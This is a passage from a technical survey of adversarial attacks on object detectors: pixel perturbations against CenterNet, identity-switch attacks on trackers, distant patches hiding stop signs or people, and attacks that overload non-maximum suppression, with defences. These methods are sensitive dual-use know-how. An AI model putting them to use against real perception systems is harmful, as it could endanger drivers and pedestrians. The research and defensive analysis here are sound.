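Dividing each gradient by its largest entry keeps one class from dominating the sum. In a photograph of ten people and one dog, for example, the dog still influences the direction of the step. After each step, the attack drops the cells whose class has changed or whose score has fallen below 0.1, and it stops when none are left. Xie and colleagues used at most $N = 30$ steps and set $\epsilon$ to 5% of the pixel range, or about 13 of 255 brightness levels, compared with 8 in the TOG experiments.

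*Transferable Adversarial Examples for Anchor Free Object Detection* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents attacking whole classes as an advance over DAG, which it says attacks one proposal per iteration. But each step of DAG uses all the proposals that the network still classifies correctly, so the two methods are more alike than the paper suggests.

### Changing only a few pixels

The sparse version uses $p = 0$. Finding the smallest possible set of pixels is computationally intractable, so Xie and colleagues adapt SparseFool, an approximate method from image classification. It works as follows:

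1. Choose the class whose target cells have the highest total score.
2. Make small changes across the whole image until other classes score highest in those cells.
3. Treat the boundary between the old and new classes as flat near this altered image, and calculate how much each pixel contributes to crossing it.
4. Return to the starting image and change the most influential pixel as far as necessary, or as far as the range from 0 to 255 allows. Continue with the next pixel until the image reaches the boundary.
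5. Check the new heatmap and repeat for any target cells that remain.

Suppose the boundary is 100 units away and the most influential pixel contributes 0.5 units per brightness level. If that pixel can change by only 120 levels, it covers 60 units. A second pixel that contributes 0.4 units per level must then change by 100 levels to cover the remaining 40. The attack therefore makes a few large changes instead of many faint ones.

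In the 2020 version of the attack, Liao and colleagues also limited how much each pixel's value could change. On 100 COCO images, fewer pixels had to change when the limit was looser, and a limit below 5% of the pixel range weakened the attack.

### Changing only part of the image

The Fast Local Attack computes the same kind of gradient as the dense attack but changes only the pixels inside squares centred on the target cells. It targets each detected centre and the cells next to it, instead of using a score threshold. On PASCAL VOC, it reduced the mAP of CenterNet with the DLA-34 backbone from 77% to 6% while changing 32% of the pixels. On COCO, mAP fell from 38% to 0.8%.

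This version addresses the first kind of replacement, by neighbouring cells, but does not specifically target new centres elsewhere on the object. Its strong results suggest that neighbouring cells are the main problem, although the squares also cover much of each object and may disrupt other possible centres.

Xie and colleagues later combined the squares with the 0.1 threshold. They also developed a version that uses the network's gradients to choose which region to change. It measures which parts of four feature maps most affect the target scores and changes only the areas that are important in all four. This avoids having to pick a size for the squares. A small square can miss an important area, such as a person's face, while a large one includes background that contributes little.

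### Results on CenterNet

The table shows what Xie and colleagues measured on CenterNet with DLA-34. The last two columns are for PASCAL VOC.

| Attack | mAP on PASCAL VOC | mAP on COCO | Pixels changed | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 37% | None | None |
| Dense, whole image | 5% | 0.2% | 99% | 1.2 |
| Dense, squares around target cells | 8% | 0.8% | 32% | 3.1 |
| Dense, regions chosen by gradient | 6% | 0.4% | 28% | 4.0 |
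| Sparse | 11% | 3% | 0.3% | 117.3 |

The dense attack is almost as effective when restricted to about a third of the image. The sparse attack lowers mAP less and takes about 100 times as long, but it changes only about 0.3% of pixels on average. That average may make the attack look sparser than it is. In the 18 example images in *Category-wise Attack*, the sparse attack changed between 2% and 11.72% of the pixels, although the averages in the same paper are all below 1%.

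Liao and colleagues suggest that COCO scores fall further because CenterNet is less accurate on COCO and therefore less confident, which makes it easier to attack. COCO's stricter IoU thresholds may also contribute, since they penalise boxes that have shifted or changed size only slightly.

On COCO, accuracy fell proportionally more for small objects than for large ones. Xie and colleagues suggest that a large object usually has more high-scoring cells, all of which the attack must suppress. Another explanation is that even when a small object is still detected, its replacement box is more likely to count as wrong. If a neighbouring cell replaces the centre of an object 16 pixels square and the box moves by 4 pixels, its IoU with the old box is only 0.60, compared with 0.90 for the person in the earlier example.

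These results do not show that CenterNet is easier to attack than Faster R-CNN. The comparison attack, DAG, reduced the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone from 70% to 5% on PASCAL VOC, a relative drop of about 93%, compared with 94% for the dense attack on CenterNet. The gap was larger on COCO, with drops of 89% for DAG and 99% for the dense attack, but the two experiments differ in the attack and the backbone as well as the head. The dense attack also changed the images more. On PASCAL VOC, its root-mean-square pixel change was about 60% larger than DAG's.

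Neither backbone was consistently more robust. On PASCAL VOC, the dense attack did slightly more relative damage with DLA-34 than with ResNet-18 (94% against 90%), but the sparse attack did less (86% against 91%).

An experiment on human pose is a fairer test of the method, because all the attacks target the same network. CenterNet can find 17 body points, such as elbows and knees, as peaks in additional heatmaps. An existing PGD-based attack reduced its score from 53% to 11%. The dense category-wise attack reduced it to 0%, but with a perturbation about three times as large. The sparse attack reduced it to 3% with a slightly smaller overall perturbation than the PGD-based attack, but took 130 seconds per image instead of 4. Choosing the target cells carefully seems to help, although the extra computation may account for some of the gain.

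### Transfer from CenterNet to other detectors

Xie and colleagues also tested the altered images on detectors that the attack had not used. They first saved the images as JPEG files, since real systems often receive compressed images. The table gives mAP for attacks computed on CenterNet with DLA-34.

| Dataset | Target detector | Clean | Dense attack | Sparse attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | CenterNet, ResNet-18 | 71% | 50% | 42% |
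| PASCAL VOC | CenterNet, ResNet-101 | 79% | 62% | 53% |
| PASCAL VOC | Faster R-CNN | 71% | 53% | 44% |
| PASCAL VOC | SSD | 74% | 67% | 62% |
| COCO | CenterNet, ResNet-18 | 29% | 10% | 7% |
| COCO | CenterNet, ResNet-101 | 37% | 12% | 9% |
| COCO | CornerNet | 43% | 13% | 12% |

The attacks transfer to detectors with quite different heads. On PASCAL VOC, the dense attack caused a relative drop of 25% for Faster R-CNN, which uses anchors and proposals, and 22% for CenterNet with ResNet-101, which uses the same type of heatmap as the source model.

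CornerNet's large drop on COCO depended on the source model's backbone, so it may not reflect a weakness shared by keypoint detectors. The dense attack reduced CornerNet's mAP by 70% in relative terms when computed on CenterNet with DLA-34, but by only 12%, to 38%, when computed on CenterNet with ResNet-18. The images computed with ResNet-18 also transferred poorly to CenterNet with DLA-34, lowering its mAP from 37% to 29%, even though the two models have the same head.

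Liao and colleagues suspect that DLA-34 produces better attacks because its heatmaps are more accurate. In a randomly chosen image containing dogs, DLA-34's high scores were concentrated on the dogs, while ResNet-18's were more spread out. One image is weak evidence, and other differences between the backbones could matter as much.

SSD was the hardest target, which Xie and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. They suggest that SSD relies less on the points that are most informative in CenterNet's heatmap. Another possible reason is that shrinking an image blurs fine patterns. The attack works on 512-pixel images, and the 2021 paper names the model as SSD300, which shrinks its input to 300 pixels.

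DAG appears to transfer very poorly, but compression complicates the comparison. After compression, SSD still scored 72% mAP on DAG's images, and CenterNet with ResNet-18 scored 65%. However, the 2021 tables show that compression also raised mAP from 5% to 60% on the Faster R-CNN that DAG was designed to fool. DAG's poor transfer therefore partly reflects its sensitivity to JPEG and may be weak evidence about whether it can affect an anchor-free detector.

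The sparse attack is also sensitive to JPEG compression. On CenterNet with DLA-34, the model used to generate the adversarial images, compression raised mAP on PASCAL VOC from 11% to 41%, compared with a rise from 5% to 7% for the dense attack. After compression, the sparse images did about as much damage to Faster R-CNN (44% mAP) as to CenterNet. Some of this damage may be ordinary corruption from scattered, strongly altered pixels. A test with the same number of random pixel changes would help separate this corruption from the adversarial effect.

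The papers also report a transfer ratio, the relative drop on the target divided by the relative drop on the source. For the sparse attack on Faster R-CNN, this ratio is 0.82 in the 2021 paper and 0.44 in the 2023 paper, although mAP on the target is 44% in both. The 2021 paper measures the source model's drop on compressed images and the 2023 paper on uncompressed images, so it is safer to compare the mAP values.

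### Moving a peak instead of erasing it

An attacker can also move an object's peak to the wrong place. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) does this to FairMOT, which tracks several people through a video. FairMOT finds people with a CenterNet head and links them across frames by position and appearance. It can keep a missing person's track for about 30 frames, so hiding someone briefly often has no lasting effect.

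The attack waits until two people overlap, then tries to make the tracker swap their identities. One part of its loss makes each person's appearance features resemble the other's. Another part moves the heatmap peaks:

$$L = \sum_{\text{new}} -(1-M)^\gamma \log M + \sum_{\text{old}} -M^\gamma \log(1-M)$$

$M$ is the heatmap score at a cell. The first sum raises scores in a 3 × 3 block around the desired centre, and the second lowers them around the old one. In effect, the attack uses a version of CenterNet's training loss with false centres as targets. The desired centre starts close to the real one and moves one cell at a time towards the other person's expected position, so the attack never has to create a distant peak in one step.

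A track is eligible for the switching attack only if another person overlaps the target with an IoU above 0.2. On MOT20, a dataset of crowded scenes, the attack succeeded on 96.5% of eligible tracks and needed an average of 3.9 altered frames per success. An attack that hid people succeeded on 84.0% and needed 6.8 frames. Removing the heatmap loss lowered the switching attack's success rate to 84.8%, a larger drop than removing the appearance loss, which lowered it to 94.0%.

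The method also worked on ByteTrack, which normally uses the anchor-free YOLOX detector and has no appearance branch. On MOT20, the method succeeded on 94.8% of eligible tracks, compared with 61.9% for hiding detections. Misplacing a detection can therefore work better than removing it even when the detector has no CenterNet heatmap.

### Attacks since 2024

Researchers have published few attacks specifically for CenterNet, FCOS or YOLOX heads since 2024. Recent work on anchor-free detectors more often targets YOLOv8. For example, *TACO*'s truck camouflage reduced YOLOv8's AP at the 0.5 IoU threshold to about 1% on unseen test images. FCOS appears mainly as a test model for existing attacks, as in *LipSSD* and *PADetBench* (2024), a benchmark of physical attacks.

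*Adversarial Tracking* (2026), a paper on attacks against the image sensors of autonomous vehicles, describes YOLOX and CenterNet as widely used detectors for driving and cites earlier work on the vulnerability of both. Most of the direct evidence on CenterNet's heatmap comes from the four category-wise papers, which are not independent. For instance, when attacks are transferred from DLA-34 at full input size, the 2023 attack with squares has the same scores as the 2020 Fast Local Attack on every detector that both papers tested.

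## Where on the image an attack can be placed

A patch on a person's body can hide the person from a detector because it changes the pixels the detector relies on most. Patches that touch no object can also make a detector miss objects, because the network scores each candidate using an area of the image that is usually larger than the candidate's box. The size of that area depends on the network's layers, especially those in the backbone.

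### How much of the image affects one score

The receptive field of an output is the part of the input image that can influence it. After one 3 × 3 convolution, each output has a receptive field 3 pixels wide. Later layers widen it by an amount that depends on the size of their window and on how far the earlier layers have shrunk the image:

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $r_l$ is the width of the receptive field after layer $l$, starting from $r_0 = 1$. $k_l$ is the width of the layer's window, and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the number of positions its window moves between outputs. The product of the earlier strides is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions. For the proposal network of Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone, the calculation runs as follows:

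| Layers | Pixels between positions | Pixels added | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 3 × 3 convolutions | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 × 2 pooling | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Two 3 × 3 convolutions | 2 | 8 | 14 |
| 2 × 2 pooling | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Three 3 × 3 convolutions | 4 | 24 | 40 |
| 2 × 2 pooling | 4 | 4 | 44 |
| Three 3 × 3 convolutions | 8 | 48 | 92 |
| 2 × 2 pooling | 8 | 8 | 100 |
| Three 3 × 3 convolutions | 16 | 96 | 196 |
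| 3 × 3 window of the proposal network | 16 | 32 | 228 |

The result matches the 228 pixels that Ren and colleagues give for this version of Faster R-CNN. They call this the "effective" receptive field, but the usual name today is the theoretical receptive field, the area containing every pixel that can influence a given output.

Bochkovskiy and colleagues give 725 pixels for CSPDarknet53, the backbone of YOLOv4. It has 29 convolutions of 3 × 3, five of which halve the resolution. Grouping them by the distance between positions gives

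$$1 + 2\,(2 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 2 + 3 \cdot 4 + 9 \cdot 8 + 9 \cdot 16 + 4 \cdot 32) = 725$$

so this figure is correct too. YOLOv4's neck widens the field further. The largest window in its spatial pyramid pooling block spans 13 positions that lie 32 pixels apart, which adds 384 pixels and brings the total to at least 1,109. In a 416-pixel image, every score on the coarsest grid can therefore depend on every pixel.

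Most of those pixels, however, have very little influence. In a single row of pixels, two layers with windows three pixels wide connect an output to five pixels. The centre pixel has three paths to the output, its immediate neighbours have two each, and the outermost pixels have one each. After ten such layers, the field is 21 pixels wide, but 97% of the paths start within 5 pixels of its centre. The smaller area where a change noticeably affects the output is called the effective receptive field. Because a trained network's weights are not all equal, researchers have to measure this area rather than calculate it from path counts. An attacker can partly make up for weak connections by using extreme pixel values and optimising the pattern for those connections.

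### Patches on the object

A patch on an object lies near the middle of the receptive fields of the candidates that could detect that object. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) covered about 85% of a person's body with an adversarial clothing texture designed for high-mounted surveillance cameras. The texture hid the person from YOLOv2 in 89.7% of cases and from Faster R-CNN in 79.2%. White, grey and random patterns over the same area did so in 13% to 17% of cases on YOLOv2 and about 6% on Faster R-CNN, so covering the body explains little of the effect.

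A worn patch also moves with its wearer and always covers the same share of the body, but it shrinks in the image as the person walks away. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* measures its success rates with a 24 cm printed patch 0.5 to 1.5 metres from the camera, so they may not hold for a person across a street.

### False boxes and missing objects

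A patch away from the objects can lower mAP in two ways. It can make the detector miss real objects elsewhere, or it can make the detector draw false boxes on the patch itself. Suppose a set of photographs contains ten people and a detector finds all of them with a confidence of 0.8, for an AP of 1. If a patch adds ten false "person" boxes with a confidence of 0.95, they rank above the real ones. Half of the boxes needed to reach all ten people are then wrong, and AP falls to 0.5. A patch that hides five of the ten people and adds no false boxes also gives an AP of 0.5. AP therefore doesn't distinguish between these two failures, although the difference would matter a great deal to a driver.

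*DPatch* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), one of the first patch attacks on detectors, works by attracting candidate boxes. It places a small square patch in the top-left corner and trains it as if it were the only object in the image. A 20 × 20-pixel patch labelled "tv" reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC from 75.10 to 0.98. In both Faster R-CNN and YOLO, the candidate boxes were concentrated on the corner with the patch.

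But false television boxes lower only the AP for televisions, and AP was also below 10 for each of the other 19 classes, so the detector must also have missed or mislabelled real objects. The results for patches without a target class are less clear, because the text gives an mAP of 0 for both detectors, while the tables give 2.90 for Faster R-CNN and class scores that average 3.4 for YOLO.

DPatch has a more serious flaw, which Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, pointed out. Its pixel values could go beyond the range that an image can contain, so nobody could print or display the patches. Lee and Kolter repeated the method on YOLOv3 and COCO with valid colours. They compared it with their own attack, which raises the detector's ordinary loss for the real objects in the image:

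| Patch | mAP at a confidence threshold of 0.001 | mAP at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 40.9 |
| DPatch method, valid colours | 39.6 | 26.8 |
| Lee and Kolter | 13.8 | 7.2 |

They suggest that DPatch struggles because its training target is a single box at the patch. Once the detector recognises the patch, the loss is low, even if the detector still finds the real objects. In their attack, every grid cell that overlaps a real object contributes to the loss.

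Lee and Kolter write that their patch can go anywhere in the image and hide objects far away from it. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks. They placed the patches at random, so some covered objects. They describe the DPatch method as only marginally better than a random image, which suggests that pasting almost anything into the photographs would have lowered mAP by many points. Their plots also show that most candidate boxes were at the patch, and they did not remove these boxes before computing mAP. In a webcam test with a printed patch, objects disappeared without being covered, but the effect was weaker on distant objects, and the patch failed to hide some that the detector was confident about.

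*Suppress with a Patch* (Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues, 2022) separates these effects better by comparing the number of objects YOLOv3 detects with an adversarial patch to the number it detects with a plain white patch in the same place. Objects that the patch covers are missing from both counts. False boxes raise the count for the adversarial patch, so they make the attack look weaker instead of stronger. With a 100 × 100-pixel patch, which covers 5.8% of the image, an average of 73.5% of the objects disappeared. Some of these objects overlapped the patch, so the figure doesn't measure only distant effects.

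### Moving a patch around the image

A patch can work at many positions in an image, but only if the attacker trains it to. Liu and colleagues concluded that DPatch's position makes no difference, because patches aimed at the class "bike" left an mAP of 25.14 in a fixed corner and 25.51 at random positions. However, the patch tested at random positions had also been trained at random positions. Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained a patch in the centre of the image, where it succeeded 95% of the time. Shifting it by a single pixel cut its success rate to about 18%, plausibly because the network repeatedly halves the resolution, so a small shift changes how the pattern lines up with the positions that each layer samples.

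Averaging over random positions also hides the effect of distance between the patch and the object. *Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024) measured this effect by inserting Lee and Kolter's patch at many points in a photograph of household objects and recording YOLOv3's confidence in a tennis racket. The patch stopped working about 400 pixels from the edge of the racket's box. If that distance was measured in the camera's 1,280-pixel frames and YOLOv3 shrank them to its usual 416 pixels, it was only about 130 pixels in the network's input.

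YOLOv3's backbone has the same theoretical receptive field as YOLOv4's, which extends 362 pixels in every direction. The patch therefore seems to have stopped working at a distance well below this limit, which is expected if the effective receptive field is much smaller. But the map covers only one scene, one object and one patch, and Schack and colleagues note that the radius within which a patch works depends on the size of the patch, the object and the resolution.

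A much more complete map of patch locations exists for image classifiers. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) reports testing ten patches at three sizes, at every second pixel position, on 50,000 photographs. A detector would need a separate map for every object, because it labels each object instead of giving the whole photograph one label as a classifier does.

Placing the patch right beside its target avoids most of the loss from distance. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Bounding-Box Triggers*, trained a printed sign to hang below a stop sign without touching it. One part of their loss lowers the detector's highest confidence for "stop sign". Another, called feature guidance, pushes the features in the detector's neck towards those it would produce if a grey rectangle covered the stop sign. They tested the triggers on 500 COCO images and counted those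 in which the detector missed the stop sign:

| Method | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kolter's original method | 24.0% | 6.7% |
| The same method with the confidence loss | 35.8% | 32.0% |
| PGD with the confidence loss | 62.2% | 51.0% |
| Best result with feature guidance and an adaptive step size | 66.6% | 58.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from targeting the stop sign's confidence directly and from better optimisation. Feature guidance and the adaptive step size add less than 8 points on either detector. In a driving simulator, the full method made YOLOv3 miss the stop sign for 58.9% of a nine-second approach, compared with 36.7% for PGD. The printed version was less stable from far away, where it filled little of the frame, and it stopped working at viewing angles of about 50 degrees.

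Patches near an object can also fail completely in physical tests. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), a drone filmed a Jeep driving past patches on the ground or carrying a four-foot patch on its roof. The researchers expected the detector to draw false boxes inside the patches and miss objects around them, but they found no frame in which the patches worked as intended.

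### A corner patch that hides one class

The clearest evidence that a distant patch can hide real objects comes from Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*. They put a 100 × 100-pixel patch in the top-left corner of 416 × 416 images, covering just under 6% of the area. For each of the 20 PASCAL VOC classes, they kept only the images in which no object of that class touched the patch. They also removed any false boxes at the patch before computing AP, so that the attack could not succeed merely by attracting boxes.

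The attack lowers YOLOv2's probability for the chosen class at the grid cells where its objects are, and leaves objectness alone. With a separate patch for each image, the results were:

| Patch in the corner | mAP |
|---|---|
| None | 76.04 |
| White | 76.33 |
| Random noise | 76.20 |
| An object that doesn't fit the scene | 75.93 |
| Adversarial | 55.42 |

The three control patches made almost no difference, so the 20-point drop in mAP comes from the adversarial patch's pattern. The drop also reflects real lost detections, because Saha and colleagues used a confidence threshold of 0.005, at which an object can still count as detected after losing most of its confidence. A system that discards detections below 0.5 might miss more objects than the fall in mAP suggests.

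The same patch can work on many images. Saha and colleagues trained one patch per class on half of the images and tested it on the rest, and mAP fell from 76.85 to 56.24. The effect varied widely between classes, with AP falling from 79.25 to 29.66 for aeroplanes and from 87.59 to 42.07 for trains, but only from 77.39 to 77.12 for dining tables. On KITTI driving scenes, where the corner rarely contains people or cars, similar patches cut AP from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for people.

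Attacking objectness instead of class worked about as well, with an mAP of 58.49, although it used eight times as many steps per image. In the earlier experiments with patches held in front of people, objectness was by far the better target. One likely reason for the difference is that, to remove a box here, the attack must push objectness below the threshold of 0.005, which is difficult from a corner.

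### Reducing a detector's use of context

If distant patches work by exploiting context, a detector with less access to context should resist them. Saha and colleagues tested this by replacing the filters in every YOLOv2 layer after the sixteenth with 1 × 1 filters, which cannot combine neighbouring positions. By the formula above, this shrinks the theoretical receptive field from 566 pixels to 182. The patch then did not lower the mAP, which was 59.55 on clean images and 59.57 on attacked ones.

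Clean accuracy fell by about 17 points. The drop was greatest for large objects, as Saha and colleagues had expected. AP fell from 76.96 to 43.04 for sofas but only from 49.70 to 43.48 for bottles. A detector needs a wide receptive field to recognise a sofa, even if it ignores the sofa's surroundings.

Their preferred defence therefore adapts to the size of each object. During training, they measure how strongly each position in an intermediate layer influences a detection, and scale these influences so that they add up to 1. If $\hat{\beta}_{ij}$ is the share at position $(i, j)$ and $B$ is the detected box, the extra loss is

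$$L = -\sum_{(i,j) \in B} \hat{\beta}_{ij}$$

If 70% of the influence comes from inside the box, the loss is −0.7, and training can lower it by raising that share. The detector keeps its large filters but learns to rely less on what lies outside each box.

The table compares this gradient penalty with the other defences. Saha and colleagues computed new patches for each trained model, so no defence's results were improved by testing it on patches designed for a different network.

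| Version of YOLOv2 | Clean mAP | Attacked mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.85 | 56.24 |
| 1 × 1 filters in the late layers | 59.55 | 59.57 |
| Gradient penalty | 76.09 | 64.84 |
| Training with objects pasted into the wrong scenes | 65.67 | 60.35 |
| Penalty on gradients at the input pixels | 65.80 | 48.97 |
| Adversarial training, 30 attack steps | 70.47 | 50.47 |
| Adversarial training, 2,000 attack steps | 64.01 | 41.55 |

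The gradient penalty gave the highest accuracy under attack and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than a point, but it removed only about half of the damage. The remaining drop probably occurs because the penalty reduces the influence of distant regions in the later layers without eliminating it. Information from outside the box can also enter in the layers before the penalty applies, but that probably isn't the main cause, because the patch didn't affect the version with 1 × 1 filters, which has the same early layers.

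Two simpler defences failed against patches trained to overcome them. Blurring the image restored mAP to 71.53, but a patch trained with blurring reduced it to 53.25. A separate network recognised images with patches 98.27% of the time. When Saha and colleagues trained patches to fool both this network and the detector, the network's accuracy fell to 5.54% and the detector's mAP was 57.66, almost as low as before.

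### Whether two-stage detectors resist distant patches

Although a two-stage detector classifies each region separately, a patch outside a region can still affect its classification, because the features that RoI pooling crops for the second stage already contain context. With VGG-16, a proposal of 336 × 224 pixels draws on an area of 516 × 404 pixels, about 90 pixels beyond the box on every side.

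Whether Faster R-CNN uses less context than a one-stage detector depends on its backbone. With VGG-16, it has a receptive field of 228 pixels in images that are typically 600 pixels high, while YOLOv2 has a receptive field of 566 pixels in a 416-pixel image. But with a standard ResNet-101 backbone, the formula gives Faster R-CNN's proposal network a receptive field of 867 pixels, which is larger than the 725 pixels of YOLOv4's backbone.

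In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors*, Li, Bian and colleagues (2018) provide the most direct test of attacks placed in the background. They made faint changes inside a few background regions of 2,000 COCO images to attack five versions of Faster R-CNN and eight one-stage detectors. The attack starts with up to three regions for each group of nearby objects, and keeps them away from the objects by at least 20% of the longest side of the largest box. It then enlarges each region in whichever direction adds the strongest gradient.

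Their loss has separate parts for lowering the scores of real objects, displacing the boxes of real objects and creating false objects in the background. The table gives the relative drop in mAP for each part alone and for all three together, calculated from the average mAP of each group:

| Target of the attack | Faster R-CNN, five backbones | Eight one-stage detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of real objects | 33% | 24% |
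| Boxes of real objects | 30% | 30% |
| False objects | 20% | 38% |
| All three | 41% | 43% |

One-stage and two-stage detectors lost about the same share of their accuracy overall. When the attack targeted the scores of real objects, Faster R-CNN lost more than the one-stage detectors, even though the limit on changes to its images was stricter. Li and colleagues allowed an average (root-mean-square) change of about 4.5 brightness levels within the regions for Faster R-CNN and 8.1 for the one-stage detectors. These results contradict the idea that two-stage detectors are protected by using less context.

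Faster R-CNN did better against false objects, which fits the earlier argument that a false proposal must also get past the second stage, though the stricter limit may explain some of the difference. The result could reasonably count as an advantage of the second stage for users who worry about false alarms, but not for those who worry about missed pedestrians.

The differences between backbones are more revealing. The receptive fields below come from applying the formula to the standard version of each network, and they include the proposal network's window. The drops are for all three parts of the attack combined.

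| Faster R-CNN backbone | Theoretical receptive field | Relative drop, all objects | Smallest objects | Largest objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 228 pixels | 33% | 77% | 5% |
| MobileNet | 251 pixels | 42% | 93% | 11% |
| ResNet-50 | 323 pixels | 38% | 87% | 9% |
| ResNet-101 | 867 pixels | 45% | 80% | 31% |
| ResNet-152 | 1,347 pixels | 47% | 77% | 40% |

The detectors with small receptive fields barely lost accuracy on the largest objects, while the two with large receptive fields lost about a third or more. This is expected, because if an object is 400 pixels wide and the receptive field is 228, a proposal score computed at the object's centre doesn't depend on the background. Small objects have plenty of background within every one of these receptive fields, and all five versions lost most of their accuracy on them.

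The five backbones also differ in depth and clean accuracy, so comparing them can't prove that the receptive field is the cause. But the pattern is consistent with Saha and colleagues' experiment on YOLOv2, in which they changed the late filters of one detector and the effect disappeared.

Here too, the damage declined steadily as Li and colleagues moved the regions further from the objects, despite the large theoretical receptive fields. The changes also transferred poorly. Those computed on Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 lowered YOLOv3's mAP only from 49.0 to 48.3, so the threat comes mainly from attackers who have the target's weights.

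### Distant patches and CenterNet

None of these studies of distant patches tested CenterNet, and nearly all of the detectors they did test use anchor boxes. The YOLO model in *DPatch* may be an exception. Liu and colleagues describe its default grid as 7 × 7, like that of the original YOLO, which had no anchors, but Lee and Kolter call it YOLOv2. Liao and colleagues did test a local attack on CenterNet, but it changed squares centred on the detected objects, so their results don't show whether a distant patch would work.

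CenterNet's receptive field is large enough that a distant patch could affect its detections. With a ResNet-18 backbone, the calculated receptive field is 435 pixels wide before the upsampling layers, so a heatmap score can depend on image content more than 200 pixels away in a 512-pixel image. A peak and its neighbouring cells are only 4 pixels apart and share almost all of their receptive fields, so a distant patch that lowers one score may well lower the others.

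Corner pooling may be another weakness of CornerNet and Duan's CenterNet, since it can pick up features from far along a row or column. A patch to the right of an object and level with its top edge could therefore directly affect the score of the object's top-left corner, without relying on the outer part of a receptive field, where influence is weak. An experiment could test this by moving the same patch along that row and then just off it.

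## Attacks on the removal of duplicate boxes

Non-maximum suppression (NMS), the step that removes duplicate boxes, has no learned weights, but its output and running time depend on the boxes it receives. An attacker who controls those boxes can fill the output with false detections or make NMS take so long that the detector responds too late. Detectors without NMS avoid most of the delay but can still report false boxes.

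### How NMS chooses boxes

NMS starts with the boxes whose confidence is above the detector's threshold. In its basic form, it handles each class separately:

1. Sort the boxes by confidence.
2. Move the box with the highest confidence to the output.
3. Compute the IoU between this box and every remaining box, and delete those above a limit, such as 0.45.
4. Return to step 2 and continue until no boxes remain.

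Suppose a detector predicts four "person" boxes, all 100 pixels wide, 200 high and at the same height in the image:

| Box | Confidence | Left edge | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 100 | Kept | |
| B | 0.8 | 120 | Deleted (IoU with A is 0.67) | |
| C | 0.7 | 160 | Remains (IoU with A is 0.25) | Kept |
| D | 0.6 | 180 | Remains (IoU with A is 0.11) | Deleted (IoU with C is 0.67) |

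NMS outputs A and C, which is correct if two people are standing close together. But NMS uses only scores and overlap, so it would still keep C if B, C and D were false boxes.

### Why more boxes take more time

Four boxes form six pairs, and $n$ boxes form $n(n-1)/2$. An ordinary driving image might leave 80 boxes above the threshold, or 3,160 pairs. If all 22,743 candidates of a 608-pixel YOLOv4 passed the threshold for the same class, there would be

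$$\frac{22{,}743 \times 22{,}742}{2} = 258{,}610{,}653$$

pairs, or about 259 million. This is an upper limit for the step-by-step algorithm. In the example above, NMS needs only four of the six comparisons, because B is gone after the first round. Implementations for graphics cards often compute the overlap of every pair in advance, so deleting boxes early saves them less work.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, model the running time as

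$$T = s\left(|C|^2 + |B||C|\right)$$

Here $|C|$ is the number of boxes that enter NMS, $|B|$ is the number that leave it, and $s$ depends on the hardware. If all the boxes are identical, only one leaves and the second term is negligible. If none overlap, they all leave and the time doubles. The number entering NMS therefore matters much more than the number leaving it. With few boxes, fixed overheads account for most of the time, so it hardly changes.

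Even if NMS deletes nothing, it makes $(n-1) + (n-2) + \dots + 1$ comparisons for $n$ boxes. This total is quadratic, although *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) describes the worst case as factorial.

The time NMS takes can also depend on the classes of the boxes. If the 22,743 boxes were spread evenly over 80 classes, handling each class separately would involve only about 3.2 million pairs. A newer version of NMS shifts the boxes of each class to a separate area, so that boxes of different classes never overlap, then processes all boxes together. Shapira and colleagues found that an attack aimed at a single class slowed the class-by-class version far more than an untargeted attack did, while the newer version took about as long under either attack.

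### Making NMS keep false boxes

*Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) attacks the overlap test by shrinking the boxes until they no longer overlap, so NMS keeps them all. In the earlier example, the centres of the four boxes are at least 20 pixels apart. If an attack shrinks each box to 15 pixels wide without moving its centre, the detector reports four people instead of two.

The simplest of their three loss functions is, for one class,

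$$L = \mathbb{E}_i\left[(s_i - 1)^2 + \left(\frac{w_i h_i}{WH}\right)^2\right]$$

where $s_i$ is the confidence of box $i$, $w_i$ and $h_i$ are its width and height, and $W$ and $H$ are those of the image. The first term pushes the confidence towards 1, so that the box passes the threshold. The second shrinks the box. A box with a confidence of 0.1 that fills a fifth of the image contributes 0.81 + 0.04 = 0.85, while a tiny box with a confidence of 0.9 contributes about 0.01.

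Of the other two losses, one directly minimises the IoU of every pair of boxes, and the other shrinks the boxes and pushes their centres apart. Both need pairwise calculations, and the main target, YOLOv3, has 10,647 candidate boxes, or about 57 million pairs.

Daedalus raised the share of false positives in the output to 99.9% and lowered mAP to 0. Wang and colleagues printed the perturbation on posters that disrupted detectors in the real world. To attack unknown detectors, they optimised a single perturbation against YOLOv3, SSD and RetinaNet together. They argue that this attack is realistic because people reuse the same few models. Of 1,696 object-detection projects they found on GitHub, 1,561 used one of seven detectors, and many loaded the same trained weights.

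### Making NMS slow

The loss for the Phantom Sponges universal perturbation has three parts. The first raises the confidence of only those candidates still below the threshold. The second shrinks the boxes. The third favors perturbations that keep a box close to each original detection.

The last goal conflicts with the first. Shapira and colleagues report these averages for YOLOv5s, a small anchor-based detector, on driving images:

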